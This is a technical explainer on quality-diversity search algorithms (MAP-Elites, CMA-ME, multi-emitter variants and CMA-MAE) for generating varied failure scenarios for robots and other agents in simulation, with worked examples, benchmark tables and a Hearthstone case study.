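# Quality-diversity algorithms for finding varied failures of agents in simulation

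## Searching for many different failures at once

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for a large collection of solutions instead of a single best one. The user names a few features that should vary across the solutions, and the algorithm tries to find the best solution for each combination of those features. QD grew out of evolutionary robotics, where researchers wanted one run to produce many different ways of walking. Researchers now also use it to test robots and other autonomous agents in simulation. In these tests, the best solution is a scenario in which the agent does badly, and the result is a map of failures across the conditions the tester chose.

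*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot arm that helps people cook. The user steams vegetables and empties the boiling water into the sink, and the arm then puts the pot back on the stove. The system does well in a user study. Later it goes into a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user gets distracted and leaves the water in the pot. The arm lifts the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches its torque limit and drops the pot. A closer stove or an empty pot would probably have prevented the accident, so a test that varies one condition at a time can easily miss it.

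User studies cover only a few environments and kinds of behaviour. Simulating typical users many times shows how the system performs on average but seldom reveals rare failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) point out in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* that the worst possible scenario, which an optimiser would search for, is often easy to find and unlikely to happen, such as a user steadily pushing the joystick in the wrong direction. Testers would rather know how noisy a person's input can get before the system breaks, or how close together two objects can be before the robot confuses them.

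### Stating the problem

Treating the kitchen story as a search problem requires scenario parameters, an objective and measures. The scenario parameters θ are the numbers that define one test, here the positions of the objects and the settings of a simulated user. The objective f is a single score that the tester maximises, and in a failure search it usually rises as the agent does worse. The measures m, which many researchers call behaviour descriptors or behaviour characteristics, are the quantities along which scenarios should differ. For the cooking robot, Nikolaidis takes m₁ to be how rationally the user appears to behave and m₂ to be the distance between pot and stove. The accident then has a low m₁, a high m₂ and a high f.

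The same kind of search can be used on very different agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and searches for starting positions from which a trained football agent does much worse than a reference player would.

Formally, θ is a vector of n numbers, f(θ) is one number, and m(θ) = (m₁(θ), …, mₖ(θ)) is a vector of k numbers, with k usually much smaller than n. Call the set of all values that m can take S, the measure space. The quality-diversity problem is then:

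for every s in S, find the θ that maximises f(θ) subject to m(θ) = s.

This is hard because the tester generally learns m(θ) only by running the scenario. The distance to the stove follows directly from θ, but how rational the user appears depends on what happens during the run. Many different θ can also give the same measures. Mouret and Clune (2015) remark in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that anyone who could step directly through the measure space could search it exhaustively and would need no special algorithm.

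Since S is continuous, the problem as stated has infinitely many parts. The usual remedy is to lay a grid over S and divide it into M cells. This grid is the archive, and the best scenario found so far for a cell is that cell's elite. The goal becomes

max Σ f(θᵢ), summed over the cells i = 1, …, M,

where θᵢ is the scenario stored in cell i.

### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a scenario. The QD-score is the sum of the objective values of all elites, with an empty cell counting as 0. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) use it as their main measure in *Quality Diversity*. Some researchers divide the score by the number of cells. Filling a cell with a negative objective value would lower the score, so testers who use negated task performance as the objective first add a constant to keep it from going below zero.

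Suppose the cooking robot's archive has only four cells, and the objective is the time the task takes, cut off at 10 seconds. Two searches might return the following.

| Cell | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted user, far stove | 10 | 10 |
| Distracted user, near stove | 8 | 5 |
| Attentive user, far stove | 6 | 4 |
| Attentive user, near stove | empty | 3 |
| Coverage | 75% | 100% |
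| QD-score | 24 | 22 |
| QD-score per cell | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Search B fills more cells, but search A has the higher QD-score because its scenarios are harder. The two measures also diverged in a maze benchmark for QD algorithms, which had no agent under test. Pugh and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated robots and sorted them into 1,024 cells by the directions in which the robots drove. Most runs of one algorithm scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Three other runs also filled every cell but scored only 421,000, 680,000 and 791,000. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end.

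High coverage does not mean that a search has found many failures, because the agent may handle the scenario in a filled cell perfectly well. In the table above, the 3 in the last row of search B is mild evidence that the robot copes when the user is attentive and the stove is near, though a longer search might still find something worse there. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no scenario has those measures or because the search failed to find one. They therefore define coverage as a share of the cells that can be filled, whereas Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide by all cells, so percentages from different grids are not comparable.

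### MAP-Elites

The simplest widely used QD algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Fontaine and Nikolaidis applied it to a robot arm that a user steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot infers from the joystick which bottle the user wants and helps by moving towards it. Nine numbers define a scenario: two coordinates for each bottle, and five sideways disturbances, each between −0.05 and 0.05, that push the simulated user off a straight path. The objective is the time until the arm reaches the bottle the user wants, with a limit of 10 seconds. In one of their set-ups, the measures are the distance between the bottles, divided into 25 intervals, and the overall size of the user's deviation, divided into 100 intervals, which makes 2,500 cells.

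1. Initialise. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the permitted ranges, simulate each one, and put it in the cell to which its measures belong.
2. Pick an elite. Choose one of the stored scenarios, all with equal probability.
3. Perturb it. Add a small amount of random noise to a copy of its parameters, and draw again if the result falls outside the permitted ranges.
4. Evaluate the copy. Run the simulation and record the objective and the measures.
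5. Place or discard. If the copy's cell is empty, store it. If the cell has an occupant, keep whichever of the two has the higher objective. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, here at 10,000 scenarios.

The noise in step 3 is normally Gaussian:

θ′ = θᵢ + σ N(0, I),

where θᵢ is the chosen elite, N(0, I) is a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the step. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 0.01 for the bottle positions and 0.005 for the disturbances.

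The loop fills the archive without aiming at any particular cell. A copy of a scenario near the edge of the occupied region sometimes lands a little further out, and can then become a parent itself. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment with small neural networks. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but over many generations their lines of descent passed through distant regions of the map. Researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones, and they are the reason to expect one joint search to do better than a separate optimisation for each cell. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, call this the central hypothesis of the field: neighbouring cells probably have similar solutions, and a candidate that a separate search would discard because it has the wrong measures for one cell may suit another.

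Gaussian noise treats all directions alike. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, proposed an alternative that later work often calls the line operator. It picks a second elite θⱼ at random and adds a step along the line that joins the two:

θ′ = θᵢ + σ₁ N(0, I) + σ₂ (θⱼ − θᵢ) N(0, 1).

The last factor is a single random number, so all parameters move together. For example, a parent might be at (0.2, 0.9) and a second elite at (0.8, 0.3), where the first number is the distance of the stove and the second is the attention of the user. With σ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.2, the values in their experiments, a random number of 1 makes the directed part of the step (0.12, −0.12), so the stove moves away and the user becomes less attentive. If the random number is negative, the directed part points away from the second elite. The directed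 part shrinks as the elites get closer to each other, while the small Gaussian term still allows some exploration in every direction.

The operator relies on the fact that elites often share traits even when they behave very differently, and so occupy a small part of the parameter space. It helps a great deal where this holds. On a mathematical test function with 100 parameters, it needed fewer than 10,000 evaluations to reach a best value that plain Gaussian noise did not reach in 100,000. The gain was modest for the gaits of a six-legged robot, where the elites seemed to fall into several separate clusters. There it filled 7,274 of 10,000 cells after 500,000 evaluations, compared with about 6,700. Neither experiment was a search for failures. In such a search, the operator would probably help more when an agent's failures have a common cause than when they have several unrelated ones, since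 a point between two kinds of failure in the parameter space may not cause a failure at all.

### Why random sampling misses the edges

If a tester draws scenarios at random and sorts them into cells afterwards, many cells can stay empty, because an even spread of parameters does not give an even spread of measures. For example, the measure might be the mean position of n objects placed independently and uniformly on a line from 0 to 1. Its expected value is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1/√(12n), which is about 0.29 for one object, 0.065 for 20 and 0.029 for 100. With 100 objects, only about one scene in 2,000 has a mean outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and fewer than one in 10²³ has a mean below 0.2. If the tester divides the line into ten equal intervals, practically every one of these scenes lands in the middle two.

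Averages show this narrowing especially clearly, but other measures narrow in a similar way. In the joystick task, the user's deviation is the square root of the sum of the five squared disturbances, and it can range from 0 to 0.11. Under uniform sampling, deviations cluster around 0.065. A deviation below 0.01 requires all five disturbances to be tiny at once, which happens about once in 19,000 draws, so a random search of 10,000 scenarios would more likely than not miss such accurate users entirely. Yet Fontaine and Nikolaidis found their most surprising failure in that part of the archive. When one bottle stands closely behind the other, the arm stops at the nearer one and never reaches the farther one, even with an almost perfect user.

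The experiments compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that looks for a single best solution. Each method tested 10,000 scenarios, and the figures are averages over five trials. One grid uses an estimate of the user's rationality instead of the deviation.

| Coverage by grid | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and rationality, 2 bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
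| Bottle distance and deviation, 2 bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Bottle distance and deviation, 3 bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

MAP-Elites also had the highest QD-score on every grid, for example 10,128 against 3,464 for random sampling on the first grid. Most of that lead comes from filling more cells. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average completion time of 6.4 to 7.8 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.2 to 7.2 for random sampling and 7.2 to 8.4 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES, which optimises for a single goal, found slightly harder scenarios per cell but filled far fewer cells.

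### Four practical difficulties

MAP-Elites reduces the narrowing seen with random sampling but does not remove it. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this on a benchmark function with two measures, each the sum of half the parameters. MAP-Elites filled 40.4% of the cells with 20 parameters and 15.6% with 100, even though the size of its noise had been tuned for coverage. As before, independent noise of size σ on each of n parameters shifts their average by only about σ/√n, because the individual changes largely cancel. Nikolaidis lists reaching all the cells as the first of four difficulties. The CMA-ME algorithm, which the 2019 paper introduced, tackles it by learning which combined changes to the parameters improve the archive.

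Scenarios also need to be realistic. Random parameters can put the pot where the arm cannot reach it, or put decorative objects on top of it. Such a scenario may get a high objective value, so an elitist archive will keep it even though the tester learns nothing about the robot from it. A tester can write explicit rules against impossible scenes. Rules for what makes a kitchen look like one in a real home are harder to write, so some researchers search the inputs of generative models trained on human-made examples.

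Simulation is also slow. The joystick scenarios were deterministic, so each needed only one rollout (a single simulated run), and 10,000 of them took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads. When the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, each evaluation requires averaging over many rollouts. Other applications of MAP-Elites use far more evaluations. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give 20 million as typical for finding about 15,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. At one minute per evaluation on a single machine, 10,000 scenarios would take about a week and 20 million would take about 38 years. Much of that time goes into simulating early scenarios that better ones soon replace, where a rough prediction of the outcome might have been enough.

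The last difficulty is choosing which scenarios to keep. Storing every scenario would use a lot of memory, and because new scenarios are generated from stored ones, this choice also affects where the search goes next. The standard MAP-Elites rule works poorly when many scenarios tie. Every run that hits the 10-second limit has the same objective value, so once such a run occupies a cell, no later scenario can replace it, and the objective can't guide the search any further. The layout of the grid also matters, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures. Splitting each of 50 measures into just two intervals gives 1.13 × 10¹⁵ cells. A tester can instead fix the number of cells and spread them evenly through the measure space, but with many measures each cell becomes very large, and Nikolaidis warns that new scenarios may all fall into the same one.

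## Steering the search with covariance matrix adaptation

MAP-Elites perturbs every scenario with the same kind of noise, regardless of what earlier perturbations achieved. In the kitchen test, most of the scenarios that recently entered the archive might have a farther stove and a less attentive user than their parents, but MAP-Elites would still be just as likely to move the stove closer next time. CMA-ME (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites) uses these recent successes to choose the direction of its next steps. Its learning rule comes from CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), the single-goal optimiser from the joystick experiments.

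### How CMA-ES learns a direction

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. For a search over n parameters, C is an n × n matrix that sets how widely the candidates spread in each direction and which parameters tend to change together. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the method for minimising a function. Maximising a function only requires reversing the order in which candidates are ranked.

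1. Sample. Draw λ candidates, θᵢ = μ + σ N(0, C).
2. Rank. Evaluate the candidates and sort them from the highest objective to the lowest.
3. Move the mean. Replace μ with a weighted average of the best q candidates, Σ wᵢ θᵢ, where the weights are positive, fall with rank and add up to 1. A simple choice is to select the best half and to set the weights in proportion to q, q − 1, …, 1.
4. Reshape the covariance. Replace C with (1 − c) C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ, where c is a learning rate and yᵢ = (θᵢ − μ)/σ is the step that led from the old mean to a selected candidate.
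5. Adjust the step size. Increase σ if the mean has recently kept moving the same way, and decrease it if the moves have cancelled out.
6. Restart. When the distribution has shrunk around one point, begin again somewhere else. Otherwise return to step 1.

An example with two parameters shows what step 4 does. The first parameter is the stove's distance and the second is the user's attention. C starts as the identity matrix, so the candidates spread equally in all directions. Suppose CMA-ES selects a single candidate, whose step was y = (2, −2), and the learning rate is 0.2. The product y yᵀ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4), so the new C has the rows (1.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6). The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.55 along the direction of the successful step and falls to 0.89 at right angles to it. The next candidates will more often combine a farther stove with a less attentive user.

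They will also more often combine a nearer stove with a more attentive user, because y and −y give the same product. To recover the sign, CMA-ES keeps a running sum of the mean's recent moves, which Hansen calls the evolution path. Moves in a consistent direction lengthen the path, and moves back and forth shorten it. CMA-ES also adds the product of the path with itself to the covariance matrix, which gives extra weight to a direction the mean has moved in several times in a row.

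Step 4 measures the selected steps from the old mean. Hansen compares this with measuring the selected candidates from their own average. On a function that rises steadily in one direction, measuring from the old mean widens the distribution in that direction, while the alternative narrows it and can stall the search long before it reaches a peak.

Learning a covariance matrix takes many evaluations. The matrix has 210 separate entries for 20 parameters and 5,050 for 100. With the learning rate Hansen recommends for step 4, most of the information in the matrix comes from roughly the last 4n² evaluations, where n is the number of parameters. That is 1,600 evaluations for 20 parameters, 40,000 for 100 and 4 million for 1,000. The evolution path can speed this up considerably, but a tester with a slow simulator and many scenario parameters may run out of budget before the matrix has adapted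 much.

CMA-ES uses the objective values only to sort the candidates, so doubling all the values or taking their logarithms would not change the search. A tester can therefore give CMA-ES a different goal by changing the sorting rule, which is how CMA-ME turns it into a quality-diversity algorithm.

### Several searches that share one archive

CMA-ME runs several adapted copies of CMA-ES, called emitters, each with its own mean, step size and covariance matrix. A scheduler cycles through the emitters and evaluates the candidates they propose. Every candidate competes for a place in a single archive under the usual MAP-Elites rule. When an emitter restarts, it takes a randomly chosen elite as its new mean and resets its covariance matrix. Elites therefore serve as stepping stones, as in MAP-Elites, but each one can start a whole local search.

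Fontaine and colleagues proposed three types of emitter, which differ in how they rank candidates and when they restart.

| Emitter | Ranks candidates by | Restarts when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising | Objective f | The CMA-ES search converges |
| Random-direction | Distance moved along a random direction in the measure space | No candidate in a batch changes the archive |
| Improvement | New cells first, then the gain Δ | No candidate in a batch changes the archive |

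The optimising emitter is ordinary CMA-ES except that it restarts from an elite. The random-direction emitter picks a random direction in the measure space, for example towards less rational users and farther stoves, and ranks each candidate by how far its measures lie in that direction. The objective doesn't affect this ranking, although the archive still keeps only the better of two scenarios that fall into the same cell. The improvement emitter uses both the objective and the measures.

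### Ranking by improvement

The improvement Δ is the amount that a candidate adds to the total objective of the archive. If the candidate's cell is empty, Δ = f(θ). If an elite θₑ occupies the cell, Δ = f(θ) − f(θₑ). The improvement emitter ranks candidates that fill an empty cell above those that beat an existing elite, and sorts each group by Δ.

Suppose an emitter has proposed four scenarios, and the objective runs from 0 to 100.

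| Scenario | Cell beforehand | f | Δ | Rank in CMA-ES | Rank in CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 95 | 70 | −25 | 3 | 4 |

CMA-ES ranks the scenarios B, C, D, A, and CMA-ME ranks them A, B, C, D. If the new mean is a weighted average of the top two candidates, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, CMA-ES places it two thirds of the way from C to B, and CMA-ME places it two thirds of the way from B to A. Scenario D has little influence on CMA-ME, and it has none in the original algorithm, because the emitter updates its distribution using only candidates that changed the archive.

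In a failure search, this means that the emitter moves toward a scenario in which the agent does quite well (A, with f = 20) and away from a serious failure (B, with f = 90), because the search had not yet tested A's conditions. A ranking by Δ alone would have put B first. The ranking also changes as the archive fills. Once A and B are in the archive, a duplicate of either would have an improvement of zero, so the emitter has to search elsewhere to make progress.

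*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) interprets this rule mathematically. An ordinary gradient points in the direction in which a function rises fastest per unit of distance in the parameters. A natural gradient measures distance by how much the sampling distribution changes, so it does not depend on the units a tester chooses for the parameters. Earlier theoretical work had shown that CMA-ES approximately follows the natural gradient of whatever function ranks its candidates. If a single function produces the same order as the two-stage ranking, CMA-ME approximately follows the natural gradient of that function.

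The plain QD objective, the sum of f over all cells, does not produce this order, since it would rank B above A. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore add a fixed bonus K for every filled cell:

J₂ = Σ [f(θᵢ) + bᵢ K],

where bᵢ is 1 if cell i holds a scenario and 0 if it is empty, and K is more than twice the largest possible difference between two objective values. With objective values from 0 to 100, K could be 201. Adding A to the archive then raises J₂ by 221, B raises it by 60 and C by 5, which is the CMA-ME order. The proof covers three cases:

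- If one candidate fills a new cell and the other improves an old one, K outweighs any possible gain in the old cell.
- If both fill new cells, both receive K, and their objective values decide.
- If both improve old cells, neither receives K, and their gains decide.

Nikolaidis describes CMA-ME more loosely as following a natural gradient of the QD objective itself. The bonus matters in practice because it makes the algorithm always prioritize filling a new cell over improving the scenario in an old one. The argument also holds only for one step at a time, because every batch changes the archive and therefore J₂. Fontaine and Nikolaidis assume that CMA-ES is robust enough to cope with these small changes.

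### The linear-projection benchmark

Fontaine and colleagues first tested CMA-ME on the benchmark where MAP-Elites lost coverage as the number of parameters grew. The benchmark has no agent or simulator, and its measures are two sums of parameters. A parameter between −5.12 and 5.12 adds its own value to the sum. Outside that range, a parameter θᵢ adds 5.12/θᵢ, so a value of 5.12 adds 5.12 while a value of 6 adds only 0.85. To reach the edge of the measure space, a search has to push all the parameters towards the limit together and shorten its steps as it gets close, because large steps would overshoot the limit.

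The objective is one of two standard test functions. The sphere function has a single smooth peak, where every parameter equals 2.048, and the Rastrigin function covers a similar slope with many small peaks. Fontaine and colleagues rescaled both so that the best value is 100. They tried 101 noise sizes for MAP-Elites and kept 0.5, which gave the best coverage. CMA-ME also started from 0.5, without tuning, and ran 15 emitters of one type, each with batches of 37 candidates. The first version of the paper, from December 2019, gives these results for the sphere.

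| Method | Coverage, 20 parameters | QD-score, 20 parameters | Coverage, 100 parameters | QD-score, 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 14.4% | 120,210 | 7.0% | 58,128 |
| MAP-Elites | 40.4% | 337,125 | 15.6% | 133,547 |
| CMA-ME, optimising | 10.0% | 94,009 | 3.2% | 30,933 |
| CMA-ME, random-direction | 61.5% | 438,574 | 28.3% | 234,482 |
| CMA-ME, improvement | 59.5% | 501,514 | 20.9% | 190,230 |

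With 20 parameters, the improvement emitter fills about 50% more cells than MAP-Elites. The random-direction emitter fills slightly more than the improvement emitter, but with worse solutions. The scores are consistent with a grid of 10,000 cells, in which case the average elite would score 84 for the improvement emitter and 71 for the random-direction emitter. With 100 parameters, the improvement emitter's advantage over MAP-Elites shrinks to about five percentage points, and the random-direction emitter leads in both coverage and QD-score. On the Rastrigin function, the improvement emitter covered 64.5% of the cells with 20 parameters, compared with 40.4% for MAP-Elites, and 26.0% with 100 parameters, compared with 14.7%.

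The optimising emitter does worse than plain CMA-ES, which it closely resembles. It fills fewer cells and has a lower QD-score on both functions, and its best solution on the sphere is slightly worse. It does better only in the best value found on the 20-parameter Rastrigin function, with 96.9 against 94.7. Its coverage is probably poor because nothing in its ranking keeps the 15 emitters apart. They all climb towards the same peak, and do so again after a restart. Sharing an archive evidently helps little unless the ranking takes the archive's contents into account.

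Fontaine and Nikolaidis later ran the sphere version with 1,000 parameters for 10,000 iterations. CMA-ME filled 1.2% of the cells, about the same as plain MAP-Elites, while MAP-Elites with the line operator filled 14.3%. The number of parameters was not the only obstacle, because CMA-ME did much better on a simulated planar arm with 1,000 joints, where the measures are the gripper's position. It filled 57.0% of the cells, compared with 35.8% for the line operator and 8.1% for plain MAP-Elites. The arm has no equivalent of the sharp penalty for overshooting, which may explain much of the difference.

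### Playing strategies for Hearthstone

Fontaine and colleagues also tested CMA-ME on Hearthstone, a two-player online card game. Each solution is a strategy, encoded as the 104 weights of a small neural network. On every turn, a simulator searches through the possible sequences of actions, and the network scores the resulting positions. Every strategy uses the same deck, a difficult-to-play Rogue deck that a top-ranked player had used in 2019. The opponents use six decks from an earlier study, some built to win quickly and others to prolong the game.

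The objective is the average difference in health between the two players at the end of a game. The measures are the player's average hand size and the average number of turns per game, on a 100 × 100 grid. This search is for strong and varied playing strategies rather than failures, so a high objective means the player does well.

Each trial evaluated 50,000 policies over 200 games each, or 10 million games in total. One trial took 12 hours on a cluster with 499 worker machines and would have taken about eight months on one of those machines. The results are averages over five trials.

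| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 16.5% | 15,275 | 43.4% |
| MAP-Elites | 21.2% | 30,122 | 48.6% |
| CMA-ME, improvement | 28.9% | 63,396 | 64.1% |

CMA-ME has more than twice the QD-score of MAP-Elites, because it fills about a third more cells and its average elite scores about 55% higher. More surprisingly, it also finds a much better single player than CMA-ES, which searches only for a single best solution. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES got stuck on aggressive strategies, which tend to be the ones that win a few games early in the search. Finding something better may require going through slower strategies first, and an archive that rewards long games for their length keeps those strategies available.

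A win rate near 50% over 200 games has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and picking the best of thousands of such estimates favours those that are high by chance. This bias affects all three methods and is unlikely to account for the 15-point gap between CMA-ME and MAP-Elites. It matters more for a failure search in a simulator with randomness, where an elitist archive will hold some scenarios that look worse for the agent than they are.

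### Mixing emitter types

The benchmark results suggest that no emitter type is best at everything. Random-direction emitters spread quickly, improvement emitters combine spread with quality, and optimising emitters find the highest peaks. The most useful type depends on the problem and can change during a run. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2021) therefore lets different types work on the same archive. It uses the three types from CMA-ME and adds a fourth, the random emitter, which is MAP-Elites with the line operator.

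At any time 12 emitters are active, and each produces 50 candidates per generation. The algorithm selects these emitters from a pool of 48, with 12 of each type, so it can fill all its slots with one type if that type works best. An emitter based on CMA-ES stays active until it converges or until none of its candidates in a generation enters the archive. This includes the optimising emitter, which in the original CMA-ME runs until it converges. The random emitter keeps no state between generations and returns to the pool after each one.

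A bandit algorithm decides which emitters fill the free slots. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying out machines and using the one that has paid best so far. For an emitter, the payoff is the share of its candidates that enter the archive. The algorithm, a version of UCB1 (Upper Confidence Bound), picks the emitters with the highest values of

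R(e) + ζ √(log t / N(e)),

where R(e) is the average payoff of emitter e, N(e) is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, t is the total number of trials and ζ is a constant, here 0.05. The second term is large for emitters with a short record. Suppose there have been 1,000 trials in all. One emitter has an average payoff of 0.30 over 400 trials, which gives it a value of 0.307. Another has an average of only 0.28, but over just 20 trials, and its value is 0.309. The algorithm picks the second one, because it might turn out to be better. Cully uses only data from the last 50 generations, so that an emitter's early success does not count in its favour for ever.

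Cully compared this version on six tasks with four algorithms that each use a single emitter type. None of the tasks is a search for failures. Each run lasted 20,000 generations, or 12 million evaluations, and he repeated each experiment 20 times.

| Task | Parameters | Measures | Final QD-score of the mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 100 | Two sums of parameters | Behind improvement emitters, inconclusive |
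| Rastrigin | 100 | Two sums of parameters | Ahead of all four |
| Rastrigin | 100 | First two parameters | Ahead of all four |
| Planar arm | 100 | Gripper position | Behind MAP-Elites, significant |
| Six-legged robot, walking straight | 36 | Ground contact of each leg | Ahead of all four |
| Six-legged robot, walking in all directions | 36 | Final position | Behind MAP-Elites, inconclusive |

Cully says the mixed version is at worst equivalent to the best competitor, which is a little generous because it clearly lost on the arm. He attributes MAP-Elites' strength on the arm to the line operator, since most weighted averages of two good arm postures are also good. The stronger argument for mixing is that the single-type algorithms are unreliable. MAP-Elites did very well on the arm and the task of walking in all directions, but on the sphere it needed 20,000 generations to reach a score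 that improvement emitters reached in fewer than 500. The mixture is therefore less risky for a tester who does not know in advance what kind of problem a new simulator will pose.

Much of the benefit remains without the bandit algorithm. Cully also tested a fixed mixture with three emitters of each type, and its final scores were close to those of the adaptive version. The adaptive version mainly reached similar scores sooner, for instance in half as many generations on the arm. Early on, it favoured the emitter types that suited the task, such as random-direction emitters on the sphere, but after about 2,500 generations it usually chose a nearly even mix.

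By then it had used 1.5 million evaluations. A search of 10,000 scenarios, like the one in the joystick task, would last only 17 generations at this batch size, so the bandit algorithm would have little time to learn. For a search that short, a fixed mixture is probably more sensible.

### Three known weaknesses

Later experiments showed that CMA-ME can also do worse than MAP-Elites. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) list three weaknesses of CMA-ME and address them by gradually raising the standard for entering each cell.

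CMA-ME tends to stop optimizing the objective too early. In the example with four scenarios, B raised its cell from 30 to 90. If a scenario in the next batch scores 95 in the same cell, it gains only 5, and any scenario that fills an empty cell will rank above it, even one with an objective value of 1. The emitter is therefore likely to leave the region just as it starts to find high objective values. If an agent's worst failures take many small steps to find, the archive may end up with many mild failures instead.

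Flat objectives are another problem. If all scenarios have the same objective value, each cell gives the emitter useful feedback only when it is first filled. After that, no candidate can improve on the elite, and the emitter restarts repeatedly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested this on a version of the linear-projection benchmark whose objective is constant over a wide range. CMA-ME filled 34.5% of the cells, compared with 47.1% for MAP-Elites and 52.2% for MAP-Elites with the line operator. Failure searches often use objectives that are flat over large regions, such as a score that records only whether the agent crashed, or the capped completion time in the joystick task.

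CMA-ME also does poorly when the archive has few, large cells. On the sphere version of the benchmark with a grid of 100 × 100 cells, it covered 42.8%, compared with 50.8% for MAP-Elites, although it had beaten MAP-Elites on a grid of 500 × 500. Fontaine and Nikolaidis say the likely cause is that a coarse archive changes too quickly for the covariance matrix to adapt. Grid size may not be the whole explanation, because the scores in the 2019 paper are also consistent with a grid of 10,000 cells, and CMA-ME was well ahead in that experiment. CMA-ES stopped after 50,000 evaluations there, while the later comparison ran for 10,000 iterations with a batch of candidates in each. CMA-ME may therefore lead while many cells are still empty and lose its advantage once most of the reachable cells are full.

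## Keeping the search in promising regions with gradual acceptance thresholds

CMA-ME tends to leave a region early because the threshold for entering a cell immediately rises to the score of the best scenario found there. CMA-MAE (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing) raises the threshold gradually, so the search stays longer in regions with high objective values. Fontaine and Nikolaidis show that the same change also helps with flat objectives and coarse grids.

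### The threshold rule

Every cell has an acceptance threshold t, which starts at a minimum value t₀ that the tester chooses. The tester also chooses the archive learning rate α, between 0 and 1, which controls how fast the thresholds rise.

1. Evaluate. Simulate a candidate, find its cell and compute its improvement, Δ = f − t.
2. Accept or reject. If f is greater than t, put the candidate in the cell. Otherwise discard it and leave t unchanged.
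3. Raise the threshold. After accepting a candidate, replace t with (1 − α)t + αf.
4. Update the emitter. Once the batch is complete, rank its candidates by Δ and let CMA-ES adapt to that ranking. If CMA-ES has converged, restart it from a random scenario in the archive.

A candidate only has to beat the threshold, so it can replace a better scenario. Implementations therefore keep a separate record of the best scenario found for each cell, and the tester receives this record at the end.

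Suppose a search finds scenarios with an objective value of 100 in the same cell five times in a row. CMA-ME computes improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With t₀ = 0 and α = 0.5, CMA-MAE computes 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The incentive to stay in the region fades gradually under CMA-MAE, which leaves time to look for better scenarios nearby.

Under CMA-ME, scenario B from the previous section raised a cell from 30 to 90, so a later scenario that scored 95 in that cell gained only 5. If the cell's threshold had been 30 and α were 0.1, B would have raised the threshold only to 36, and the later scenario would have gained 59. With t₀ = 0, the later scenario would rank far above one that fills an empty cell with an objective value of 1.

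When α = 0, CMA-MAE ranks candidates exactly as CMA-ES does, because every threshold stays at t₀ and subtracting the same number from every score does not change their order. When α = 1, a cell's threshold rises to the score of each accepted scenario, so the improvement in an occupied cell is the same as in CMA-ME. CMA-ME also ranks candidates that fill new cells above all others, and CMA-MAE does the same if t₀ is a large negative number. For example, with objective values from 0 to 100 and t₀ = −201, a candidate improves an empty cell by at least 201 and an occupied cell by at most 100.

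The equivalence with CMA-ES holds only if CMA-ES restarts from a scenario in the archive. The equivalence with CMA-ME holds only if CMA-ME, unlike its original version, restarts only when CMA-ES converges and learns from the top half of each batch.

### Crash or no crash

The thresholds help when the objective is flat, as in a region where every scenario causes a crash and so f = 1. With t₀ = 0 and α = 0.01, a cell's threshold after v visits is 1 − 0.99ᵛ, so another crash there exceeds the threshold by 0.99ᵛ. This improvement is 1 for an unvisited cell, 0.90 after 10 visits and 0.37 after 100. The search therefore drifts towards cells it has rarely visited.

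Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove a general version of this. If the objective has the same value C everywhere, α lies strictly between 0 and 1, and t₀ is below C, then CMA-MAE ranks candidates in the same order as an algorithm that counts the visits to each cell and puts the least visited first. They call this density descent, because the search moves down a histogram of its own past visits. The proof relies only on each visit raising the cell's threshold, so that candidates in more visited cells improve on it by less, and on CMA-ES using only the order of the candidates. Any other update rule that raises the threshold at every visit would have the same property.

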